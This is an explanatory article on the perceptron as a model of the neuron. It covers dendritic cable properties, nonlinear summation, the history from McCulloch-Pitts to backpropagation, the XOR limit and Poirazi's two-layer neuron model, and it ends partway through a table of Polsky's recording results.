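# The perceptron as a model of the neuron, and the dendritic computation it leaves out

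## The parts of a nerve cell and the formula that stands for them

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed function to give one output. Artificial neural networks consist of many such units connected together. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first version in 1943 as a model of the nerve cell, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added a way to train it.

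Neuroscientists call a model of this kind a point neuron, because it treats the cell as if all its inputs arrived in one place. Real nerve cells receive most of their input on dendrites, thin branches that can stretch for hundreds of micrometres, and signals on those branches can weaken, block or amplify one another on the way to the cell body. Modern AI still relies almost exclusively on the point neuron, according to *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of what dendrites might offer AI. A network can make up for many limitations of its units, so whether this is a loss depends on whether the question is what a single unit can compute, what a network can represent or learn, or how many units and how much training or energy the network needs.

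### From synapse to spike

The usual example is the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex and hippocampus. Several short basal dendrites spread from the base of its soma, or cell body. A single long apical dendrite rises from the top and ends in a spray of fine branches called the tuft. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* (Ramaswamy and Markram, 2015) reviews the large cells of cortical layer 5, whose tuft reaches layer 1, at the surface of the cortex. According to Hu and colleagues, the basal dendrites tend to receive mostly incoming sensory signals, while the apical dendrite tends to receive mostly feedback from other brain areas.

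A signal starts when another neuron fires. That neuron's axon, its output fibre, meets the dendrite at a synapse, usually on a tiny knob called a spine. A pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 typically has about 8,000 excitatory synapses (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues, 2026, *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*). When a spike arrives at one of them, it releases glutamate, which opens channels in the dendrite's membrane and lets positive ions flow in. At rest, the inside of the cell is some 65 to 70 millivolts (mV) below the outside. The inflow depolarises the membrane, meaning it shrinks that difference, for a few milliseconds. This brief rise in voltage is called an excitatory postsynaptic potential, or EPSP. Inhibitory synapses open other channels that counteract the rise.

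The bump spreads along the dendrite to the soma and into the first stretch of the axon. One EPSP is usually too small to trigger a spike. If enough EPSPs overlap, the voltage crosses a threshold, sodium channels open in a chain reaction, and the cell fires a spike. *Principles of Dendritic Integration* (Spruston, Stuart and Häusser, 2016) cites simultaneous recordings from the axon and soma in which the spike appears in the axon first. The spike then travels down the axon toward the next cells. In most neurons it also travels back into the dendrites, where it is called a back-propagating spike.

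### The weighted sum

The formula compresses all of this into one line:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each x is an input, each w is its weight, and b is the bias, a constant that shifts the total. In the original version, f is a step function, so the output is 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The bias is then the threshold with its sign reversed, and the unit is called a linear threshold unit. Suppose it has two on/off inputs, each with a weight of 1. With b = −2 it turns on only when both inputs are on (a logical AND), and with b = −1 it turns on when at least one is on (an OR). No choice of weights and bias makes it turn on only when one input is on and the other is off, a limit that mattered a great deal in the perceptron's later history.

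Backpropagation trains a network by working out how each weight affects the final error, which requires a function with a useful slope. A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so these networks use functions such as the sigmoid and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 as the total z grows. The ReLU outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

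| Symbol | Nearest thing in the cell | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| x | Spike or no spike in an input cell, or its firing rate | A rate averages away the moments at which spikes arrive |
| w | Voltage change at the soma that one synapse causes | Training can flip a weight's sign; a synapse does not normally switch between exciting and inhibiting |
| b | Distance from resting voltage to threshold | Background input keeps shifting that distance |
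| f | Curve relating steady input to firing rate | The curve changes with the noise in the input |
| output | A spike, or a firing rate | A ReLU has no ceiling; a neuron does |

The weight matches a real synapse less closely than the table suggests. Brunel, Hakim and Richardson (2014), in *Single neuron dynamics and computation*, stress that real synapses are partly random and depend on their own history. Some weaken over a run of spikes as they use up transmitter, while others strengthen. The sigmoid used for f has some biological basis, because simple spiking models produce a smooth, rising, roughly S-shaped curve of firing rate against input. But that curve describes the average response to steady input. When the input changes quickly, describing the same models' response also requires a filter over time.

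Anyone who applies the formula to a real neuron takes on four assumptions:

- An input's position on the cell does not matter.
- Inputs do not affect one another before the sum.
- Nothing depends on when inputs arrive.
- One number captures the cell's output.

### Voltage fades along a thin cable

A dendrite is electrically a narrow, leaky tube of salt water. Current that enters at a synapse can flow along the inside, against the resistance of the fluid, or leak out through the membrane. With every micrometre some of it escapes, so less is left to drive the voltage further on. For a steady voltage V₀ applied to a long uniform cable, the result is exponential decay:

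V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ), with λ = √(d·Rₘ / 4Rᵢ)

Here d is the dendrite's diameter, Rₘ is the resistance of its membrane, and Rᵢ is the resistance of the fluid inside. The length constant λ is the distance over which the voltage falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. A dendrite four times as thick has a length constant twice as long.

Brief signals fade faster than steady ones because the membrane also stores charge and absorbs part of any quick pulse. *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* (Tran-Van-Minh, Cazé and colleagues, 2015) gives figures for small inhibitory cells of the cerebellum, whose dendrites are about 100 micrometres long. Their length constant is about 300 micrometres for steady voltages and 50 for fast synaptic ones. By the equation above, a steady voltage would keep 72% of its size over 100 micrometres and a fast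 one 14%.

In layer 5 pyramidal cells the losses are larger still. Spruston and colleagues cite direct recordings in which EPSPs shrank more than 40-fold between dendrite and soma, and the finest branches, where the loss should be worst, are too small for electrodes. Cornejo and colleagues recorded from thin basal dendrites in living, lightly anaesthetised mice by using a fluorescent protein that reports voltage, while an electrode recorded from the soma. Isolated inputs about 100 micrometres from the soma produced on average 23 mV in the spine, 15 mV in the dendrite next to it and only 0.6 mV at the soma, where cable theory had predicted 2.7 mV. "Isolated" here means only that the imaged stretch of dendrite showed no other activity at the time. The team suspects that inhibitory synapses on the dendrite drain the current, though it did not test this directly.

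If a synapse always loses the same fraction of its signal, a modeller can include the loss in its weight, so the loss alone does not break the formula. Some neurons even seem to compensate for the loss themselves. In the hippocampal region CA1, one group of inputs produces EPSPs of about equal size at the soma whatever their distance from it, apparently because the more distant synapses have more receptors. Layer 5 cells show no such correction. In either case, position becomes a problem for the weighted sum only when the effect of one input depends on which others are active nearby.

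### Neighbouring inputs get in each other's way

The current that one synapse delivers depends on the cell's other inputs. The current through an open channel is its conductance (how easily ions pass) times the driving force, which is the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which the flow would stop. For excitatory synapses, the flow stops near 0 mV. A cell resting at −70 mV therefore has about 70 mV of driving force, and each input that raises the local voltage reduces the driving force for the next.

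Suppose a patch of dendrite has a resting leak conductance G, and each synapse on it adds G/6 when active. If the voltage has time to settle, it rises by 70 × (synaptic conductance) / (synaptic conductance + G) mV. One synapse gives 70 × 1/7 = 10 mV. Two give 70 × 2/8 = 17.5 mV, less than the 20 mV they would give if responses simply added. Summation is called sublinear when, as here, the combined response is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues explain that physiologists test for it by activating synapses one at a time, adding up the responses, and comparing the total with the response when all of them are active together. In the cerebellar cells mentioned above, two active synapses on one dendrite were enough to produce sublinear summation, while inputs on separate dendrites added linearly. A cell like that responds more strongly to scattered input than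 to the same number of active synapses clustered together.

Inhibition fits the formula worse. A negative weight subtracts a fixed amount, but many inhibitory synapses push the voltage toward a level close to rest, so they barely change it on their own. They reduce the effect of other inputs by opening a leak through which those inputs lose current. In a simulation by Spruston and colleagues, an inhibitory synapse that caused no voltage change when active alone cut a following EPSP by 35%. Measured alone, that synapse would get a weight of zero. When placed on a dendrite, it mainly reduced inputs on that dendrite and had little effect on other inputs.

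### Channels that amplify

Dendrites also contain channels that open when the voltage rises and let in more current, which raises the voltage further. The NMDA receptor, found at many glutamate synapses, is one such channel. At rest, a magnesium ion blocks it, so glutamate alone has little effect, but depolarisation pushes the ion out. The two synapses above can illustrate this with invented numbers. If 10 mV leaves the channels blocked but 17.5 mV unblocks enough of them to double the synaptic conductance, the combined response is 70 × 4/10 = 28 mV. This is well above the 20 mV expected from adding the separate responses, so the summation is called supralinear.

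If the amplification feeds on itself, the result is a dendritic spike, which comes in three main kinds:

- **Sodium spikes** are brief, lasting a few milliseconds at most. They can start in most parts of a pyramidal cell's dendrites and often die out before they reach the soma.
- **Calcium spikes** start mainly in the apical dendrite and last tens to hundreds of milliseconds. One that reaches the soma can set off a burst of output spikes.
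- **NMDA spikes** last roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds and stay within about 30 micrometres. They need glutamate as well as voltage, so they cannot travel beyond the active synapses.

A given current produces a larger voltage in a thin dendrite than in a thick one, so fairly few synapses firing together on one thin branch can trigger a spike there. The larger voltage also worsens the loss of driving force, and the strength of the input determines which effect is greater. *The kinetics of multibranch integration on the dendritic arbor*, a study of hippocampal cells, found that single tuft branches added weak inputs linearly and moderate ones supralinearly, and shifted towards sublinear summation at high intensities.

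Dendrites add their inputs linearly in some cases but not in others. Brunel and colleagues list experiments that found linear summation in hippocampal pyramidal cells and in Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. They suggest that amplifying channels may happen to cancel the passive losses. They also raise the possibility that the constant input in a living brain might smooth out the nonlinearities, since most of the evidence for nonlinear branches came from slices of tissue kept alive in a dish. However, their review cites recordings of dendritic spikes in living animals, so this input does not eliminate the nonlinearities altogether.

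### Timing, and a single output

The membrane's ability to store charge also gives each cell a memory of recent input. How long it lasts depends on the cell's time constant, the product of membrane resistance and capacitance. Inputs separated by more than two or three time constants hardly add. Spruston and colleagues put the constant at about 70 milliseconds in pyramidal cells of the hippocampal region CA3, and at about 0.2 milliseconds in the octopus cells of the auditory system, which can keep their spikes in step with tones of up to 1,000 cycles per second. The weighted sum has no term for the time constant or the timing of inputs. A modeller can apply the formula at successive time steps, but no single step length would suit both kinds of cell.

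Timing and position also interact. The same chapter simulates two synapses that fire 20 milliseconds apart on a cell with purely passive dendrites, which have no amplifying channels. Each input alone raised the soma by 6 mV in all three arrangements tested, so the weights were equal. With both synapses on the soma, the peak voltage there was 1.27 times the response to one input. With both on the apical dendrite, it was 1.40 times, because the dendrite stretched out the first EPSP and more of it was left when the second arrived. With the synapses on different dendrites, it was 1.55 times, because each input then reduced the other's driving force less.

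The last part of the formula is its single output number. This fits the neuron fairly well, because its spikes all look much the same and, for most purposes, its influence on distant cells depends on when and how often it fires. But one axon can form synapses that weaken with repeated use on one type of target and synapses that strengthen on another, so the same burst of spikes affects the two differently. Dendritic spikes also sometimes occur without an output spike, as recordings from layer 5 and hippocampal pyramidal neurons have shown. A single output value can't represent such an event, even though it changes the voltage, and often the calcium level, of the branch where it happened, and so can affect how that branch responds to its next input.

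## Rosenblatt's perceptron and the rise of the simple unit

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, gave their model neurons a soma and an axon but no dendrites, so every synapse sat directly on the soma of the next cell. They wanted to show that networks of nerve cells could carry out logic, and for that they needed a neuron simple enough to reason about. Later researchers kept the simple unit for other reasons. It first gained a training rule that provably worked, then a way to train several layers at once, and eventually hardware that computes weighted sums very efficiently.

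### Neurons as logic gates

The 1943 model rests on five assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a very short window, less than a quarter of a millisecond. That number does not depend on the neuron's past activity or on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the one at each synapse, so time advances in equal steps.
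4. A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing at that step.
5. The structure of the network never changes.

This model has no adjustable weights, although later summaries often credit it with them. One neuron can form several synapses on another, and the number of synapses acts as a whole-number weight, but the fifth assumption keeps that number fixed. The model also has no negative weights, because an active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at all rather than subtracting from its excitation.

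Experiments had not yet settled whether real inhibition was a veto or only raised the threshold. McCulloch and Pitts chose the veto for convenience, then proved that for any network built on one version, a network built on the other gives the same results, though perhaps with extra neurons and a longer delay. In the threshold version, each active inhibitory synapse raises the threshold by one, which is equivalent to subtracting one from the sum. Artificial networks today also handle inhibition by subtraction.

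Their main result concerns networks without loops. Each neuron's firing in such a network corresponds to a logical statement, built from "and", "or" and "not", about which input cells fired at which earlier steps. Conversely, for any such statement that is false when no input fires, some network contains a neuron that fires after a delay if and only if the statement is true. The statement must be false when no input fires because no neuron in the model can fire without input.

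As an example, they designed a network that reproduces a known illusion, in which a cold object that touches the skin only briefly feels hot. Their "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. Their "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired at each of the last two steps.

The same method works for XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One neuron detects "first but not second", another detects "second but not first", and a third fires if either of them does. So people could have built XOR from these neurons in 1943, about 25 years before it became the standard example of what a perceptron can't do.

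Networks with loops can keep activity circulating indefinitely, which gives them a memory. McCulloch and Pitts used this to deal with learning, in their one theorem that involves changeable synapses. A synapse that starts working only after the cells on both sides have fired together can be replaced, in a network with fixed synapses, by a loop that starts circulating activity at that moment and never stops. They thought that learning in the brain was instead a lasting physical change, since it can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. They also remarked, without giving a proof, that a network equipped with a tape it could read and write would compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

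### A machine that learned

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, argued in *The Perceptron* (1958) that logical models of this kind required wiring too specific and timing too well synchronised for a real brain. He started instead with a network whose connections were largely random and asked what it could learn.

Rosenblatt's simplest perceptron had three layers. Sensory units (S-units), each either on or off, formed an artificial retina. Each association unit (A-unit) took input from a few randomly chosen S-units and fired if excitation minus inhibition reached a threshold. Response units (R-units) combined the outputs of many A-units to give the answer. Rosenblatt called the whole network a perceptron, whereas textbooks now use the term for a single linear threshold unit with trainable weights, which corresponds to one R-unit and its incoming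 connections.

The 1958 paper doesn't contain the learning rule now named after the perceptron. Each A-unit had a "value", the strength of the signal it passed on, and in the basic version this value grew whenever the unit was active. The experimenter forced the desired response during training so that the right A-units gained value. In other versions, active units gained value at the expense of inactive ones, or rewards and punishments could raise or lower values.

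The laboratory then built the Mark I, a perceptron in hardware. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 A-units and 8 R-units. Operators set the connections from sensors to A-units by hand on a plugboard, and training changed only the connections from A-units to R-units. Each A-unit had a potentiometer, a dial turned by a small electric motor, which set the unit's output between −11 and +11 volts. The positions of the 512 dials were the machine's entire memory. Even at full voltage, a dial turned only about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute.

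To train the machine by correcting its errors, the operator showed it a pattern. If an R-unit gave the wrong answer, the operator flipped a switch beside it, and the motors began turning the dials of the active A-units connected to that R-unit. Every few seconds the operator checked whether the answer had changed. Once it had, the operator flipped the switch back and showed the next pattern.

### What Rosenblatt thought he was modelling

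Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", not a device for recognising patterns. He blamed some of the hostility to his work on the press, which had reported the first announcement with headlines about a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy.

Rosenblatt also knew how much his units left out. His book describes the dendrites and cell body as a system in which incoming signals interact, and it cites evidence that different patches of one neuron's membrane respond differently to the same kind of input. He simplified his model neurons because he could not have analysed a network of such complex units with the mathematics he had. He warned that real neurons might contain "functions which we require whole networks of simplified neurons to realize".

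Rosenblatt's choice of a simple unit was reasonable for 1962. It let him prove theorems about learning, and if the unit turned out to be too simple, he could add more of them. But he chose it because he could analyse it, and he had no experiment showing that the missing details made no difference.

### The learning rule, worked by hand

Rosenblatt's error-correction rule changes nothing after a correct answer. After a wrong one, it changes the weight of every active input by the same amount, in the direction that would help. Inactive inputs keep their weights. With a step of 1 and a bias, the modern form is:

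new wᵢ = wᵢ + (target − output) × xᵢ

new b = b + (target − output)

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn AND, so its target is 1 for the input pair (1,1) and 0 for the other three pairs. The weights and bias start at zero, and a total of zero or more again gives an output of 1. Each pass shows the pairs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The table lists only the steps at which the unit was wrong.

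| Pass | Input | Total | Output | Target | New w₁, w₂, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, −1 |
| 1 | (1,1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −2 |
| 2 | (1,1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, −1 |
| 3 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 0, −2 |
| 3 | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −3 |
| 3 | (1,1) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, −2 |
| 4 | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −3 |
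| 4 | (1,1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2, 2, −2 |
| 5 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 1, −3 |

On the sixth pass the totals are −3, −2, −1 and 0, so all four answers are right and the weights stop changing. One input ends up counting twice as much as the other because the rule stops at the first weights that work.

### When the rule is bound to succeed

A classification is linearly separable if a single weighted sum and threshold can perform it. With two inputs, this means a straight line can separate the points that should give 1 from those that should give 0. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

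Rosenblatt proved that the perceptron learning rule will classify every pattern in a finite set correctly after a finite number of corrections, provided the set is linearly separable and each pattern keeps recurring. This result, the perceptron convergence theorem, holds for any starting weights and any order of presentation that meets the recurrence condition. Rosenblatt credited several colleagues with repairing his earlier versions of the proof.

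A shorter proof, which Albert Novikoff published in 1962, takes only a few lines. Treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. Then reverse the sign of every pattern whose target is 0, so that good weights w give w·x > 0 for every pattern x. Each correction now adds a misclassified x to w. Because the patterns are separable, there is some vector u of length 1 for which u·x is at least a positive number γ on every pattern. Let R be the length of the longest pattern. Starting from w = 0, after k corrections:

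- u·w is at least kγ, because each correction adds at least γ.
- |w|² is at most kR². Adding x changes |w|² by 2w·x + |x|², and w·x is zero or negative whenever the unit gets x wrong.

Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed |w|. So kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

For AND, R² is 3 and the best possible γ² is 1/17, so the rule can make at most 51 corrections. In the example above it made 11. Rosenblatt noted that his own bounds were also poor guides to the actual number of steps.

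If the patterns are not separable, the rule never stops changing the weights, because at least one pattern is always misclassified and triggers another correction. In a machine like the Mark I, though, only the A-units' patterns of activity need to be separable, not the images on the retina. Rosenblatt proved that a suitable A-layer makes every classification possible. His construction has one A-unit for each possible image, which responds to that image alone, so the R-unit needs only a positive or negative weight for each A-unit. A retina of 400 on/off points would require 2⁴⁰⁰ A-units, or about 10¹²⁰.

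Rosenblatt called the construction uneconomical and saw a problem besides its size. A perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its retina needed more training to do so in the lower half. He also pointed out the limit of a single layer seven years before the book that made it famous. A network without A-units, in which the retina feeds the R-unit directly, cannot represent every classification, and he left it to his readers to check this.

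### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

XOR is the simplest classification that is not linearly separable. If a single linear threshold unit could compute it, its weights and bias would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each input:

- (0,0) must give 0, so b < 0.
- (1,0) must give 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0.
- (0,1) must give 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0.
- (1,1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no such weights exist for any training method to find.

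Plotted on a plane, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the two that should turn the unit on are at opposite corners. No straight line separates those two corners from the other two.

XOR and its opposite ("both or neither") are the only two of the 16 possible on/off functions of two inputs that are not linearly separable. With four inputs, only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions are linearly separable, or about 3%.

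A network with two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, can compute XOR. The first hidden unit computes OR and the second computes AND, both of which a single unit can do. The output unit gives OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1, and has a bias of −1.

| Input | OR unit | AND unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
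| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The hidden units map both inputs that should give 1 to the same point, (1,0), and a line can separate that point from the other two. The network needs the step function to do this. If the hidden units only passed on their weighted sums, the output would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is another weighted sum of the original inputs.

No single linear threshold unit can compute XOR, but three of them connected together can. An argument about dendrites that relies on a single neuron computing XOR therefore compares one complicated unit with three simple ones.

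### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of machines built on Rosenblatt's plan. Each machine has a first layer of fixed detectors that receive the input, and a single threshold unit that adds up their outputs with trainable weights. A detector can compute any function of the input it receives. One that received the whole input could solve the entire problem by itself, so Minsky and Papert asked how much of the input the detectors need to receive.

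Minsky and Papert's best-known result concerns parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors is connected to every input. On a 20 × 20 retina, a perceptron whose detectors each connect to at most 399 of the 400 points would fail, regardless of the number of detectors or their weights.

The proof represents each detector's output as a polynomial. If each detector sees at most d of the n inputs, its output is a polynomial of degree at most d, and so is the weighted sum of all the detectors. Shuffling the inputs does not change their parity, so the average of the sum over every possible shuffle still has the right sign for every input. This average depends only on how many inputs are on, and it is a polynomial of degree at most d in that number. It must change sign between 0 and 1, between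 1 and 2, and so on up to n, which makes n changes. A polynomial with n sign changes has degree at least n, so d must equal n.

Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for connectedness, which is whether a drawing forms a single piece. The number of points that some detector must see grows at least in proportion to the square root of the size of the retina. A perceptron whose detectors each see only a small, fixed number of points therefore cannot judge connectedness once the retina is large enough.

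Networks with several layers can still compute parity. The XOR network above extends to n inputs with n hidden units. The first turns on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit gives them alternating weights of +1 and −1, starting with +1, and has a bias of −1. The total is 0 when an odd number of inputs are on and −1 when an even number are. This is consistent with the theorem because every hidden unit receives every input.

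Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could compute such functions, and they proved no limit on what multilayer networks could learn. They suspected that extending their study to more layers would be sterile, but called this an intuitive judgement that others should test. Readers often mistook the judgement for a theorem. Work on neural networks shrank in the years that followed, and many accounts blame the book. But some of the shift came before it. By the mid-1960s J. C. R. Licklider, who had run the US military's main funding programme for computing research, already preferred AI based on logic.

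The main obstacle was training, because the perceptron rule needs a target for each unit it trains, and a hidden unit has none. If the output is wrong, the rule gives no way to work out which hidden unit caused the error.

Rosenblatt had tried to solve this in 1962 with a "back-propagating error correction procedure". If an active A-unit was contributing to a wrong answer, the procedure would, with some probability, change the unit's input weights so as to turn it off. If an inactive A-unit would have helped, the procedure would, with another probability, change its input weights so as to turn it on. He proved that if a solution exists and the A-to-R weights have fixed limits, the procedure finds a solution in finite time with probability 1. In one set of simulations, perceptrons with only 20 A-units had to tell horizontal from vertical bars among 40 patterns. Those with 50 inputs to each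 A-unit started out worse than those with 4, but overtook them once the input weights could change. When these weights changed too readily, however, learning became unstable, and Rosenblatt had no theory of how long training would take.

### Smooth units and backpropagation

The step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so a slight change in a hidden unit's weight normally leaves the final error unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. With a smooth function such as the sigmoid, a slight change in any weight usually changes the error a little, and calculus gives the size and direction of that change for every weight.

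A chain of two sigmoid units is enough to show how this works. The input is 1, and the hidden unit has a weight w = 0 and no bias, so its output is 0.5. The output unit has a weight v = 2 and a bias of −1, so its total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and its output is also 0.5. The target is 1. Take the error to be half the squared difference, here 0.125. Backpropagation works from the end towards the start, multiplying slopes:

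1. The error's slope with respect to the output is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
2. The sigmoid's slope at a total of 0 is 0.25, so the slope with respect to the output unit's total is −0.125.
3. The hidden unit affects that total through v = 2, which gives −0.25 for the hidden unit's output.
4. The hidden unit's own sigmoid has a slope of 0.25, and its input is 1, which gives −0.0625 for w.

Raising w by 0.1 should therefore cut the error by about 0.006, and recalculating the output confirms this. Training changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats with more examples. When a hidden unit feeds several others, the method adds the slopes that come back from all of them.

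Backpropagation's main advantage is that it takes less computation. Testing each weight separately in a network with a million weights would require running the network about a million times. Backpropagation gets all million slopes from one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take a few times as much computation as running the network once.

In 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa published the method for calculating derivatives that underlies backpropagation. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known for neural networks in 1986, when they trained networks on problems including XOR and parity. The name is unrelated to the spikes that travel back into a neuron's dendrites.

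Backpropagation lacks the perceptron rule's guarantee. With hidden units, following the slope downhill can end at a point where every small change to the weights increases the error, even though a much better set of weights exists. It can also stall on flat stretches, because the sigmoid has almost no slope when its total is strongly positive or negative. The ReLU avoids this for positive totals, since its slope there is always 1. Unlike the sigmoid, it has a corner at zero, but backpropagation only needs a usable slope nearly everywhere.

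### Weighted sums as matrix multiplication

The weighted sum also turned out to suit computers well. A layer's weights form a grid, or matrix, with one row for each unit and one column for each input. Multiplying this matrix by the list of inputs gives all the layer's weighted sums at once. If many examples go through together, their input lists form a second matrix, and multiplying the two matrices gives the weighted sums for all of them. The backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

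A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. Processing 100 examples takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions, none of which depends on the result of another unit. A chip can also fetch each weight from memory once and use it 100 times, which saves time because fetching a number can take far longer than multiplying it. Graphics processors, originally built to calculate many pixels at once, do this kind of work well, and newer AI chips have circuits designed for it.

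Interacting inputs are harder to compute. If one synapse changes the effect of its neighbours, as on a real dendrite, the computer has to calculate that interaction before it can add up the results. Some interactions would still reduce to smaller matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function after each. Others, such as currents that depend on a changing voltage, require many small time steps. A more elaborate unit therefore has to do enough more than a simple one to justify the extra computation, and this gets harder as hardware gets better at plain weighted sums.

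### What a large enough network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function. Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended this in 1993 to a much wider range of units, including the ReLU. One common version of the result, known as the universal approximation theorem, is as follows.

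Take any continuous function F of n numbers, on a closed and bounded region, and any error ε greater than zero. Let σ be any continuous function of one number that is not a polynomial. Then for some number m of hidden units there are weights and biases for which

g(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

differs from F(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. The output here is a plain weighted sum, with no step or sigmoid applied to it.

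The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it puts no limit on the number of hidden units, m, which can be enormous. A counting argument shows this for on/off inputs and threshold units. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n on/off inputs, and a single threshold unit can compute fewer than 2^(n²) of them. Networks with m hidden units and one output unit can therefore compute at most 2^(mn² + m²) functions. For 100 inputs, m must be at least about 10¹⁵ for these networks to cover every function. Most of those functions are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to compute. Useful functions may need far fewer units, but the theorem does not show which ones do.

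It also doesn't provide a way to find the weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that finding them can be hard even for a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit, the same layout as the XOR solution but with many inputs. Deciding whether such a network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. Backpropagation often finds good weights in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why. It also doesn't guarantee that a network that fits its training examples will do well on new ones.

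The theorem still settles one part of the argument about dendrites. If a neuron's output is a continuous function of a fixed list of numbers, such as the strengths and arrival times of its inputs within some range, some network of point neurons can match it as closely as anyone likes, however the neuron's branches combine those inputs. Three units are enough for XOR, but researchers need recordings and simulations to find how many are needed to match a real cell with thousands of synapses.

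## Rat cortical cells whose branches sum inputs nonlinearly

The amplifying channels in dendrites suggest one way for a single cell to contain a small network. If each thin branch boosts its own inputs without boosting those on other branches, it does the job of a hidden unit, and the soma does the job of the output unit. Neuroscientists call this the two-layer model:

output = g(v₁s(z₁) + v₂s(z₂) + … + vₘs(zₘ) + b)

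Here z₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs on the first branch, s is the curve that turns a branch's input into its response, v₁ is the first branch's influence on the soma, and g is the cell's output function. If s were a straight line, the formula would reduce to the perceptron's single weighted sum. The case for the model therefore depends on the shape of s and on whether the branches act separately.

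### A simulated cell reduced to a formula

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, started from a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell in the hippocampal region CA1. The simulation was a compartmental model, which divides the cell into many short cylinders and calculates the currents in each over many small time steps. Poirazi's code for the cell, *CA1 pyramidal neuron*, lists ten kinds of ionic current in the membrane, besides those through synaptic receptors. The team activated dozens of synapses at high frequency across the apical dendrites and recorded the simulated cell's firing rate.

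Poirazi and colleagues then tried to predict the firing rate without the simulation. Their formula takes the number of active synapses on each of the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches and applies the curve s to each number. It then adds the results and applies a sigmoid to the total to get a firing rate. The formula worked well enough for them to describe the cell as a two-layer neural network.

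The two-layer formula and a single sum differ most clearly when the number of active synapses stays fixed and only their arrangement changes. Suppose 40 equally strong synapses are active. A single sum gives the same total, and so the same firing rate, whether they sit on 4 branches or 40, while the two-layer formula can give very different rates. The two-layer formula fit a simulation, but in 2003 nobody had shown that inputs to real pyramidal cells followed one rule within a branch and another between branches.

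### Two electrodes on one branch

Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel (who had also worked on the simulation) and Jackie Schiller tested this in 2004. In slices of neocortex from 18- to 28-day-old rats, they recorded from layer 5 pyramidal cells with an electrode at the soma. The electrode also filled the cell with a fluorescent calcium dye, which made its thin branches visible under a microscope. The team then placed two stimulating electrodes next to chosen branches. They confirmed from the calcium signal that each one activated synapses on a stretch of dendrite only 3 to 8 micrometres long.

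Each stimulus usually consisted of two pulses 20 milliseconds apart. The team used the electrodes separately and then together, and compared the joint response at the soma with the sum of the separate responses. They repeated this at many stimulus strengths and with the electrodes in different places, mostly on basal dendrites.

| Placement of the two inputs | Combined response at the soma |
|---|---|
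| Same branch, 20–40 micrometres apart | Linear when weak, strongly supralinear at medium strength, slightly sublinear when strong |
| Same branch, 45–80 micrometres apart | Modestly supralinear, and only for stronger inputs |
| Same branch, more than 80 micrometres apart | Essentially linear |
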